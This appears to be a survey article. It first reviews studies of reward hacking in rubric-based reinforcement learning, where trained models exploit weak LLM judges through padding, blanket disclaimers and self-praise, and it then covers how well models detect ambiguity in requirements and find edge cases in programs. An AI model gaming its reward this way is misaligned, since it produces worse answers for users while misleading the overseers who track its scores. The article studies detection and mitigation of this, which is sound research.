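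A rising rate can also come from the judge's ordinary mistakes, which make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. But the scores also suggest that the model exploits the judge more. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 25 to 38 per cent by step 250, then fell to 36 per cent by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the same model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent, then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent and kept nearly all of its gain.

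The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35 per cent, the judge assumed something that the answer never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but in similar proportions. A rubric's author can make the first kind of mistake less likely by splitting up criteria with several parts, which are common in model-written rubrics.

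Some of the strong judge's remaining "mistakes" may not be mistakes. On a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse. Good rubrics don't make up for a weak judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that rubrics from a stronger model made smaller judges more accurate, but models trained with those judges still learned to exploit them.

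Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without a panel's scores. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The gap only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is a good one.

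### A higher score for a worse answer

The main result concerns the medical run with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When it judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
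|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger judge reduces the loss in quality but doesn't eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without the rubric.

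The wording of the panel's instructions probably made the reversal look larger. Under those instructions, a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if each statement in it is as reliable as before, though a patient who reads five false statements instead of two is still worse off. The extra length may explain much of the reversal. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria for including things, they contained more false statements, but the share of statements that were false hardly changed.

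Later work confirms that such instructions matter. When Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a different set in *Eat Your Precision*, one of their trained models won 65 per cent of comparisons against the untrained model, up from 14 per cent. They did not retest ordinary rubric training this way. However, another team's findings support the direction of the main result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies compared medical answers without a rubric after three separate training runs. On average, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent.

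### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much emphasis on what a response should include and too little on what it should avoid. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria about what to include carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria about what to avoid carried 8.6 per cent. The rest was unclassified.

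| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, % | Met before training, % | Met after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has the right style or tone | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
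| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

Disclaimers rose the most. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question, so a model trained on a rubric that rewards it can learn to add it everywhere without learning any medicine. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, but answers that met more absence criteria did not.

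The imbalance arises because an author can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead. Physician-written rubrics show the same imbalance. In HealthBench, presence criteria carry 76.1 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 22.5 per cent.

The reversal was also milder on HealthBench prompts. Where both verdicts had a clear majority, the panel preferred the trained model 68 per cent of the time when judging with the physicians' rubrics, and the untrained model 57 per cent of the time when judging without them. But Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench only for testing, so these figures don't show what happens when a model trains on physicians' rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training on human-written rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 to 425 tokens (words or pieces of words), which hints that the outcome can be different.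 The paper cautions that a model can still take shortcuts in a short answer.

### Testing the explanation

The evidence that the imbalance caused the damage is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did one training run per setting and never changed the mix of criteria, so they could not show that a more balanced rubric would prevent the damage. Two later studies changed the reward, and their results suggest that the balance of weights explains only part of the damage.

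In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model on the same collection of medical rubrics. With the usual reward, its answers beat the untrained model's on only 3.1 per cent of prompts. Giving existing absence criteria more weight raised that to 8.5 per cent, but made results slightly worse on HealthBench prompts. Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against factual errors, raised the rate from 3.1 to only 4.3 per cent.

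A different kind of penalty worked much better. The researchers had a judge split each answer into sentences and calculate the share that were both factually correct and necessary. They combined this with the share of the rubric met, using the F1 formula. The model trained this way won 68 per cent of comparisons, and its answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195. The share of the rubric met fell only from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent. The problem does seem to lie in what the rubrics don't penalise, but their few absence criteria are too narrow to fix it, however heavily they are weighted.

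This repair has a drawback for edge cases, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. If the rubric's author forgot an unusual drug interaction, a correct warning about it counts as padding and lowers the reward. Under the usual reward, the warning would have had no effect. The repair therefore makes it more important that the rubric covers the cases that matter.

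*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes most of the problem to adding up points. Its main medical experiment trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on physician-agreed criteria that were held out of training. Across three runs, the model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 per cent, while its score on the held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both held-out criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

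The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference, and deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points. A reward like this gives a model little incentive to learn the hard part of the task.

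Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the held-out score from 26.0 to 34.9. Training for shorter answers raised it only to 27.1, and changing the weights did not help. Even the best version scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the way points add up can't be the whole explanation. The effect also depends on the task, since ordinary rubric training improved the held-out score on writing prompts by 16 points.

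Some developers now correct test scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a formula that, on HealthBench's hardest questions, subtracts about 16 points for a 4,100-character answer and nothing for a 2,000-character one. This makes published scores harder to inflate, but the formula penalizes a necessary warning as much per character as padding.

### Planting a known flaw

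In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaw a model will find or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) by planting the flaw themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the usual rubric score whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on health conversations and on instruction following, in eight runs with one feature each.

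The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. It began as early as step 68, with blessings in health conversations, and as late as step 478, with self-praise in instruction following. It learned to overuse features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training rewarded them along with the good work. Models may therefore overdo harmless-looking features of good answers first.

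Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training raised that to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three runs in which the model exploited a bonus ended between 23.7 and 27.3.

The study reproduces reward hacking, but it doesn't replicate the result of Mahmoud and colleagues. The flaw was artificial, and the study measured true quality by the ordinary rubric score. It is therefore a good test of what happens when a judge has a bias, but it can't show anything the rubric leaves out.

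Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the moment when hacking began. It read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from the training logs but did not know which feature earned the bonus. The best version detected all six cases and located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late on one. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, each missed three of the six. Such an agent could help a team decide when to stop and inspect a run, but it doesn't fix the reward.

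### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that never changes gives the model a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a simple fix, removing a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step but always keeping at least three. At each step, they scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

GPT-4o-mini served as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, checked the model every 20 steps on prompts from other collections. Without dropout, the checker's score for the largest model on medical prompts peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. The table gives the checker's average score late in training, from step 400 to 600:

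| Model | Subject | No dropout, % | 30% dropped, % | 50% dropped, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. The peak scores were close, at 31.2 and 31.5 per cent in medicine. A team that can check its model regularly and keep the best version would gain little from dropout.

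The medical gains are also shaky. The team trained only once in nearly every setting, but it trained Qwen3-4B twice on medicine with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 per cent and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table disappeared when the team repeated the run. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because they are bigger and appear at both dropout rates.

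Randomly removing criteria, or dropout, works less well when a rubric repeats itself. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, at least one remains seven times in eight. A criterion for an unusual case that appears only once remains half the time. Dropout can therefore weaken an important criterion more than a repeated platitude.

Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group together. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, although the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two Qwen3-4B runs. They also suggest never dropping certain criteria, but they did not test this, and it would require first identifying which criteria to keep.

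Dropout can't supply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Rubrics written by newer models still have such gaps. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that answers written to exploit a rubric succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of tasks that had no honest definite answer. A developer can fill the gaps by revising the criteria during training, as in *MetaRubric* (2026), or by searching for exploits before training starts, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

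## Can models spot ambiguity and missing conditions in requirements?

A gap in a specification is cheapest to fix before anyone trains a model on it or builds anything from it. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that correcting a faulty requirement in a large engineering project costs about 8 times as much during design as when it is first written, about 100 times as much during testing and over 1,500 times as much once the system is running. A model that reviewed requirements reliably could catch faults while the requirements are still being written, including faults in its own drafts.

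### What reviewers look for

A requirement is ambiguous if competent readers could interpret it in more than one way. It is vague if it sets no clear boundary, and incomplete if it leaves out something the builder needs to know.

| Fault | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | "Log every return." | Returned parcels, or customers who return to the website |
| Ambiguous grammar | "Refund damaged phones and laptops." | Whether the laptops must be damaged too |
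| Ambiguous reference | "When a parcel reaches a locker, scan it." | Whether to scan the parcel or the locker |
| Ambiguous context | "Report server performance in real time." | Milliseconds to an engineer, perhaps once a day to a manager |
| Vagueness | "Pay refunds promptly." | Where prompt ends and late begins |
| Incompleteness | "Refund parcels that never arrive." | What to do if the carrier has marked the parcel as delivered |

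The server example comes from *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026). A sentence is pragmatically ambiguous when its meaning depends on what the reader already knows. Researchers define these categories differently, and some count missing details as a form of vagueness.

A careful reader can find the first three faults in the sentence itself. Incompleteness is harder to find. The requirement "Refund parcels that never arrive" is clear, but only someone who knows that carriers sometimes mark lost parcels as delivered will notice the missing condition. Many of the edge cases that matter require this kind of domain knowledge to spot.

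### Thirteen requirements from a NASA challenge

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes nine quality criteria for individual requirements. Shefa and colleagues used seven of them to test ten models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2024 and April 2026. They left out feasibility and verifiability because the background material didn't contain enough information to judge them.

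The 13 requirements came from a NASA design challenge for a robotic device that moves an object on the International Space Station. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, judged each requirement separately and then agreed on a verdict. They used the seven criteria plus two other labels, "no issues" and "unsure of category", which makes 13 × 9 = 117 yes-or-no judgments. They recorded a fault in 30 of these, or about 26 per cent. Each model then judged the same requirements 100 times.

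In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33 per cent of the experts' faults and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the sound cells. That comes to about 10 faults found, 20 missed and 10 false alarms. A model that flagged nothing would have agreed with the experts on 74 per cent of the cells, exactly Opus 4.7's median. GPT-5 found the most, 47 per cent, but wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the sound cells. (The paper's abstract credits the 47 per cent to an Anthropic model, but the results section gives it to GPT-5.)

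The next table gives Opus 4.7's average results for each criterion. The paper doesn't list the number of faults, but you can work it out from the rates. For example, the detection rate for correctness is always a multiple of one ninth, so there were nine correctness faults.

| Criterion | What it asks of a requirement | Faults | Found, % | Sound cells flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Serves a real need or a higher-level requirement | 1 | 0 | 14 |
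| Correct | Accurately reflects the need it came from | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Appropriate | Has the right amount of detail for its level of the system | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Singular | States one thing only | 2 | 29 | 17 |
| Complete | Describes the capability, its conditions and its limits sufficiently | 2 | 41 | 13 |
| Conforming | Follows an approved pattern and style guide | 10 | 44 | 45 |
| Unambiguous | Allows only one reading | 4 | 57 | 30 |

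Shefa and colleagues stress that the model missed the one necessity fault in every run, but a single fault is almost no evidence about necessity in general. The result for correctness is firmer, since the model typically found one fault in nine. To find the others, it would have had to compare each requirement with the purpose of the whole device. It did best on ambiguity, which a reader can often see in the wording.

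The two completeness faults are too few to show how well models spot missing conditions. The completeness criterion is also limited to what a single requirement leaves out, so the grid has no cell for a requirement missing from the whole set, such as one for a jammed arm.

The prompt may explain some of the misses. The model had to check each requirement against an approved style guide that the prompt didn't include, and a third of all the faults were of this kind. The prompt also defined each criterion in one sentence and gave no worked examples, so Shefa and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound. The experts' verdicts are also an uncertain standard. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed before they conferred, or how a fourth expert would have scored against them. Experienced engineers might well miss many of the 30 faults too.

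The results also varied from run to run. With the same prompt, Opus 4.7 found from 13 to 50 per cent of the faults. Pooling several runs might catch more faults, but it would also produce more false alarms. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5's successors found 27, 40 and 30 per cent, while Anthropic's models improved from 3 per cent with Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 33 per cent with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

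The models did better on 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes for a device that fetches books for wheelchair users. GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the faults in these requirements and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the cells that had no fault. Models seem more useful for cleaning up a rough draft than for finding the remaining faults in a good one.

### When a model flags nearly everything

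*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite problem. Its benchmark, Orchid, starts from 1,304 short programming tasks. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each task four times, adding a different type of ambiguity each time, and people checked about a quarter of the rewrites. Five older models, released between March 2023 and December 2024, then judged whether each original and each rewrite was ambiguous.

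Claude 3.5 caught more than 96 per cent of the ambiguous requirements in nearly every category, but its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only about 50 per cent. Since every ambiguous requirement has a clear original, a model that always answered "ambiguous" would catch them all and also have a precision of 50 per cent. In one category, Claude 3.5 flagged 97 per cent of the ambiguous requirements with a precision of 50.8 per cent, which implies that it also flagged about 94 per cent of the clear ones. GPT-4 caught 68 to 90 per cent of the ambiguous requirements and CodeLlama only 29 to 39 per cent, but neither was much more precise.

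A detector like this is of little use on a real document. If 10 of 100 requirements were ambiguous, it would flag about 94 of the 100, and the reviewer would still have to read nearly all of them.

Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers removed the sample inputs and outputs when they extracted the original tasks. Those examples often settle what an instruction means, so removing them can make a clear task ambiguous.

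Planted ambiguity also made the models' programs fail more often, by about 7 percentage points on average. On one set of tasks, GPT-4's success rate fell by about 30 points with each type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 points. Because GPT-4's drop was so similar across types, it may have another cause, such as a formatting problem.

An example from Orchid shows why missing conditions are hard to find. The original task asks for the product of the odd digits of a number. The rewrite drops the word "odd", so anyone who follows it will get 180 for 3526, although the right answer is still 15. The benchmark counts this as vagueness, but the new sentence has an obvious but unintended meaning. No reviewer could recover the missing word without knowing what the task's author wanted.

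### How the two results fit together

The gap between the two studies' headline figures is partly due to how they count success. Orchid gives a model credit for detecting an ambiguity even if the model doesn't locate it. Shefa and colleagues give credit only if the model names the right fault in the right requirement.

Switching the scoring rules brings the two studies' results much closer together. In its median run, Opus 4.7 marked only one of the 13 requirements as free of faults, and the experts had found at least one fault in every requirement. By Orchid's generous rule, its recall would be 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent. Conversely, on one set of Orchid tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98 per cent of the requirements with ambiguous grammar but located the ambiguity or explained the possible readings in only 25 per cent. In both studies, the models readily flagged requirements as faulty but often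 failed to identify the fault.

The form of the question probably also matters. Almost any English sentence has a second reading if you look hard enough, so asking whether a single sentence is ambiguous encourages the model to say yes. Opus 4.7 instead had to choose among nine labels for each of 13 requirements, and it used each label sparingly even though the prompt told it to be critical and thorough.

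Neither pattern picks out the faults that matter. Shefa and colleagues recorded whether a fault was present, but not how serious it was. Orchid comes closer because it counts an ambiguity only if two plausible readings would produce different outputs for at least one input, but that input might never occur in practice. A shop that ran either kind of review on its refund rules might be warned about the word "promptly" but not about parcels marked as delivered.

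Yang and colleagues suggest a more practical test: have a model write several programs from the same requirement and see where they behave differently. On one set of tasks, 14 per cent of pairs of GPT-4's programs behaved differently when the requirement was clear and 28 per cent when it was ambiguous. The test filters out quibbles about wording that don't affect what the programs do, but it misses errors when every program follows the same wrong reading. For example, five programs that multiply every digit of 3526 will all return 180, so the test won't reveal the misreading.

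### Requirements that models write

The studies of model-written requirements use a format called Gherkin, which describes a system's behaviour in scenarios. Each scenario gives a starting situation, an event and the result that should follow. Scenarios can cover unusual situations, but somebody still has to think of them.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had a tool called AgileGen write 22 sets of requirements for the same children's history app, from a one-sentence description about exploring different time periods through stories and games. In 16 of the 22 sets (72.7 per cent), most scenarios had no error handling or alternative flows, such as what should happen if a child selects nothing. A similar share of the sets gave no way to check success, with lines such as the user "should learn about" a subject. In 14 sets, similar scenarios contradicted each other about what had to happen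 first.

These figures come from one app and one tool, and the team collected them to motivate its own method. They show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are in general.

The team also generated 22 apps from one of these sets of requirements to see how the gaps affected the apps. Eight stopped responding when a progress bar passed 100 per cent, and four gave no warning when a user pressed "Start" without choosing anything. The other apps avoided both faults, presumably because the model that wrote the code filled in the behaviour the requirements left out.

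Zhang and colleagues propose RequireCEG, a method that maps which conditions should lead to which actions and checks the scenarios against that map. Across 40 projects, it wrote about 17 requirements files per project, compared with one for AgileGen. More scenarios give more chances to cover an unusual case, but the count doesn't show whether a user would need the added ones.

An author who starts from a law has an easier task, because the conditions are already on the page. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, gave 30 Canadian food-safety provisions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, both now old. Each model turned every provision into a specification. Ten software students then rated the 60 results, with two students for each, and their ratings were very favourable:

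| Quality | Ratings in the top two of five grades, % |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 100 |
| Relevance | 95 |
| Completeness | 94 |
| One purpose per scenario | 93 |
| Time saved | 92 |

Three-quarters of the completeness ratings were "fully complete", and none fell in the two lowest grades. The two models did not differ reliably.

The students' comments are less reassuring. In thirteen, students complained that a specification had dropped a clause, and in eight that it had dropped a whole requirement, although some comments may concern the same omission. One provision covers imported food whose label names a Canadian business. Its point is to require the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" before the name, in English and French, unless the label also shows where the food comes from. The model's specification required the name and address but omitted those words.

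Another provision requires inspectors to calculate the quantity of a liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model's version turned this assumption into a condition that inspectors could rarely meet. It displayed a warning and did not record a measurement unless the liquid was actually at 20 °C.

A specification can be rated highly despite a serious omission because the rating scale measures how much is missing, not how much it matters. A specification that includes nine clauses but omits the one about bacteria could still count as mostly complete. The raters were also students who judged by their own impressions, with no correct version to compare against. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous fault. If a specification leaves out a legal limit, software that ignores the limit can still pass every test based on that specification. Invented content is easier to catch because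 a reader can check the law and find nothing like it.

### Asking the user

If somebody knows the missing information, the obvious solution is to ask them. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this while turning English requirements for machines such as cars and robots into formulas with exact times and thresholds. In the paper's running example, the requirement is that if one signal exceeds 0.2, a second signal "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system first asks how much the second signal should decrease, then when the 30 seconds start. After each answer, it rewrites the requirement and checks it again.

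The system depends on two detectors trained for this task. The table compares their accuracy with that of five general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and of three computer science students with some basic training:

| Reviewer | Vague or not, % correct | Ambiguous or not, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| General models | 51–68 | 43–55 |
| Students | 79 | 72 |
| Trained detectors | 91 | 93 |

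The general models detected ambiguity little better than chance, much as in Orchid. Training clearly helps, but GPT-4o used the same methods to insert faults into the training and test examples. The detectors may have learned to recognise the results of those methods, and faults that people introduce by accident could be harder to spot.

Bad questions can make a model's formulas less accurate. When the five general models asked questions before writing the formulas, all of them became more accurate on the DeepSTL benchmark, by 4 to 6 percentage points, but less accurate on STL-DivEn, by 1 to 3 points. Accuracy here is the share of symbols in the correct formula that the model put in the right place. ClarifySTL reached 67 per cent on DeepSTL and 71 per cent on STL-DivEn, compared with 53 and 57 per cent for the best earlier system, which was also trained for the task but asked no questions.

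The people who answered the questions had at least three years' experience with such formulas. An ordinary user may not know how much a signal should decrease. Even a clear answer doesn't guarantee a correct formula. In the paper's example, the user explains that the 30 seconds start when the first signal exceeds 0.2, but in the printed formula they start at the beginning of the run. The formula also requires the second signal to stay below 0.5, although the user asked for a decrease of 0.5.

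### Looking up the context

A system can check whether a specification already answers a question before asking anyone. Nair and Anish's system has a model write a question for each term that might be unclear, then searches the rest of the specification for an answer. If it finds none, it searches three collections of Wikipedia articles that stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. It flags the requirement if the passages from the three collections differ too much, on the theory that readers with different knowledge would then understand the term differently.

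They tested this on two American transport specifications with 288 requirements, of which human experts had marked 76 as ambiguous. With GPT-4o-mini, the best of four small models, recall and precision each averaged about 0.75 across the ambiguous and the clear requirements. Flagging everything or nothing would give an average recall of 0.5, so the method distinguishes between the two, unlike most of the models in Orchid.

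The stand-in for an expert is crude, because reading more Wikipedia articles doesn't teach anyone how a particular road authority works. For one specification, the "novice" collection has 99 articles and the "expert" collection has 31,774.

The errors also show that the system can't distinguish important ambiguities from trivial ones. It flagged a requirement because the word "cached" could refer to several kinds of temporary storage, an ambiguity that Nair and Anish themselves call trivial. But it did not flag a requirement to determine the severity of potholes from vehicle data, although the requirement gives no scale of severity. Another requirement was that a weather system detect errors in the data it receives. The model generated the right question, which was what errors the system should detect. But the passages from the three collections were equally vague, so the system counted them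 as agreeing and did not flag the requirement.

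## How many boundary cases do models find when the cases can be counted?

Nobody had a complete list of the conditions missing from those requirements, so nobody could say what share a model had found. Programs allow a firmer test because their possible inputs often fall into a limited number of groups, all of which a reasoning tool can work out.

Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Imandra CodeLogician*, illustrate this with a short program that sets discounts. Their tool divides all possible orders into four regions, and the program treats every order within a region in the same way:

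| Customer | Order amount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Above 100 | 20 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Standard | Above 100 | 10 |
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |

A model that lists only three of these regions has missed one, though the count depends partly on how you define a case. Two of the regions give the same discount, so someone counting outcomes would reasonably say three.

The tool also gets the regions from the code, so the list includes every case the program distinguishes but may miss cases that matter to the business. If the programmer didn't consider parcels that were marked delivered but never arrived, the refund program has no separate region for them and treats them like any other delivery.

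### Five models and fifty programs

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok Code Fast 1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since replaced. The researchers wrote 50 programs based on real systems, such as warehouse robots and a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and asked the models three questions about each program. The models worked from the code alone, without formal tools.

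A region counted as an edge case if it had at least one of five properties. The refund examples here are invented:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| At least three conditions hold at once | A premium customer returns a gift bought in a sale |
| A condition requires an exact value | A return arrives on day 30 exactly |
| The usual situation is reversed | The carrier's tracking system is down |
| The outcome is counterintuitive | A customer gets back more than they paid |
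| The program breaks a safety rule or reaches an error state | The shop refunds the same order twice |

The edge-case score is the number of edge cases the model identified, divided by the number the tool found. The score for scenario coverage works in a similar way but is more generous, since an answer gets 0.25 just for acknowledging that there are many scenarios. A third score measures how close the model came to the right number of scenarios:

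score = 1 ÷ (1 + log₂(difference + 1))

A correct estimate scores 1, an estimate that is off by one scores 0.5, and an answer with no number scores 0.

| What the score measures | Mean of five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the order and structure of conditions | 0.746 | 0.810 |
| Exact conditions at which behaviour changes | 0.695 | 0.763 |
| Edge cases found | 0.597 | 0.640 |
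| Scenario coverage | 0.490 | 0.524 |
| Estimated number of scenarios | 0.186 | 0.222 |

The models found about three in five edge cases. They did best at following conditions in the code and worst at working out how many situations those conditions create together.

One of the programs approves shipping routes. Lin and colleagues asked how many distinct scenarios the program has for sea transport during geopolitical tensions. The tool found 117, but the models estimated 3, 14, 15, 15 and 60. Multiplying three levels of political risk by five kinds of weather gives 15, and multiplying that by four types of cargo gives 60. Numerical limits, such as a cargo value above 100,000, split these combinations further, and no model fully accounted for them.

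Another question was when the program could reject ordinary air cargo. All five models found both cases, because the code states the conditions. The third question required the models to infer something the code does not state. Emergency routing starts when at least three of four conditions hold, and two were given in the question. A third condition, a journey of under 72 hours, always holds for air transport because no flight in the program takes more than 24 hours. GPT-5.2 and Gemini answered correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected its initial wrong answer, and Grok answered incorrectly.

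### How much the scores prove

Imandra, the company behind the study, sells the tool that supplied the reference answers. The tool therefore scores a perfect 1.0 by definition, and its reported advantage of 41 to 47 percentage points only measures how far the models' answers differ from its own. The tool counts regions by formal analysis, so its counts are more trustworthy than a vendor's opinion, but Imandra also chose the programs and the questions.

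Four small judge models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, GPT-4o mini was the weak judge and often gave undeserved credit. Averaging the four judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but not of mistakes they share.

The score for estimating the number of scenarios is the least informative. For the 117 shipping scenarios, an estimate of 60 scores 0.146, and a much worse estimate of 3 scores 0.127. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the total. An estimate of 980 when the right number is 1,000 scores 0.185, the same as an estimate of 1 when the right number is 21.

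The definition of an edge case is also broad. A region from the shipping program that Lin and colleagues print as an example has six conditions, when three would be enough to qualify. Many of the other regions probably qualify in the same way. Like rubric recall, the edge-case score ignores how serious each missed case would be.

### Two correct rules and a wrong result

The study's best example of a costly edge case comes from the rules of the London Stock Exchange. During an auction call, the exchange collects orders without matching them. It then matches them all at once to complete the auction. Under the exchange's published rules, an order due to expire during the call stays valid until the auction is complete, so that it can be matched.

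Imandra's program implements this by moving the expiry to one tick of the clock after the auction's scheduled completion. A second rule extends the auction if it would leave certain orders unmatched. Each rule works on its own. But suppose the auction is due to complete at tick 2700, an order is due to expire at the same tick, and the extension lasts one tick:

| Tick | The order | The auction |
|---|---|---|
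| 2700 | Stays valid, because the first rule has moved its expiry to 2701 | Continues, because the second rule has moved its completion to 2701 |
| 2701 | Expires | Completes |

The program checks for expired orders before it completes the auction, so it removes the order just before the auction in which that order was entitled to trade. The first rule relies on the scheduled completion time, and the second rule changes the actual completion time. Imandra extended the exchange's rules for this example, so the example isn't evidence of a fault in the live trading system.

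An author who reviews a specification clause by clause can easily miss a case like this, since neither clause is wrong. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, most of them harmless. The refund policy could have the same problem if customers had to claim within 30 days of the recorded delivery, but only after the carrier finished its search, which can take 35 days. Both rules are sensible, but a customer whose search took the full 35 days could never claim.

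Two entries in a price list can also create a boundary that neither one mentions. Lin and colleagues analysed a fee of 0.45 basis points, or 0.0045 per cent of the trade, with a minimum of 11 pence. The minimum applies to any trade below £2,444.44, which is 11 pence divided by the rate. On a £1,000 trade, a customer therefore pays 11 pence instead of 4.5. (The paper puts this at 24 times the stated rate, but it is about 2.4 times.)

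The tool caught the auction problem by checking that an order never expires on the same tick as an auction completes, a property Lin and colleagues wanted to hold. That property is too narrow. If the extension lasted five ticks, the same order would still expire at 2701, but the auction would complete at 2705. This breaks the exchange's rule even more clearly, but the check would pass it because the two events no longer coincide. A better property would require the order to be valid when the auction completes.

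### Tests that miss a state

Models also write tests, which are specifications by example because each gives an input and the expected result. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) compared tests written by seven models with the 737 human-written test cases in DesBench, a set of 30 Java projects. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, are all now old.

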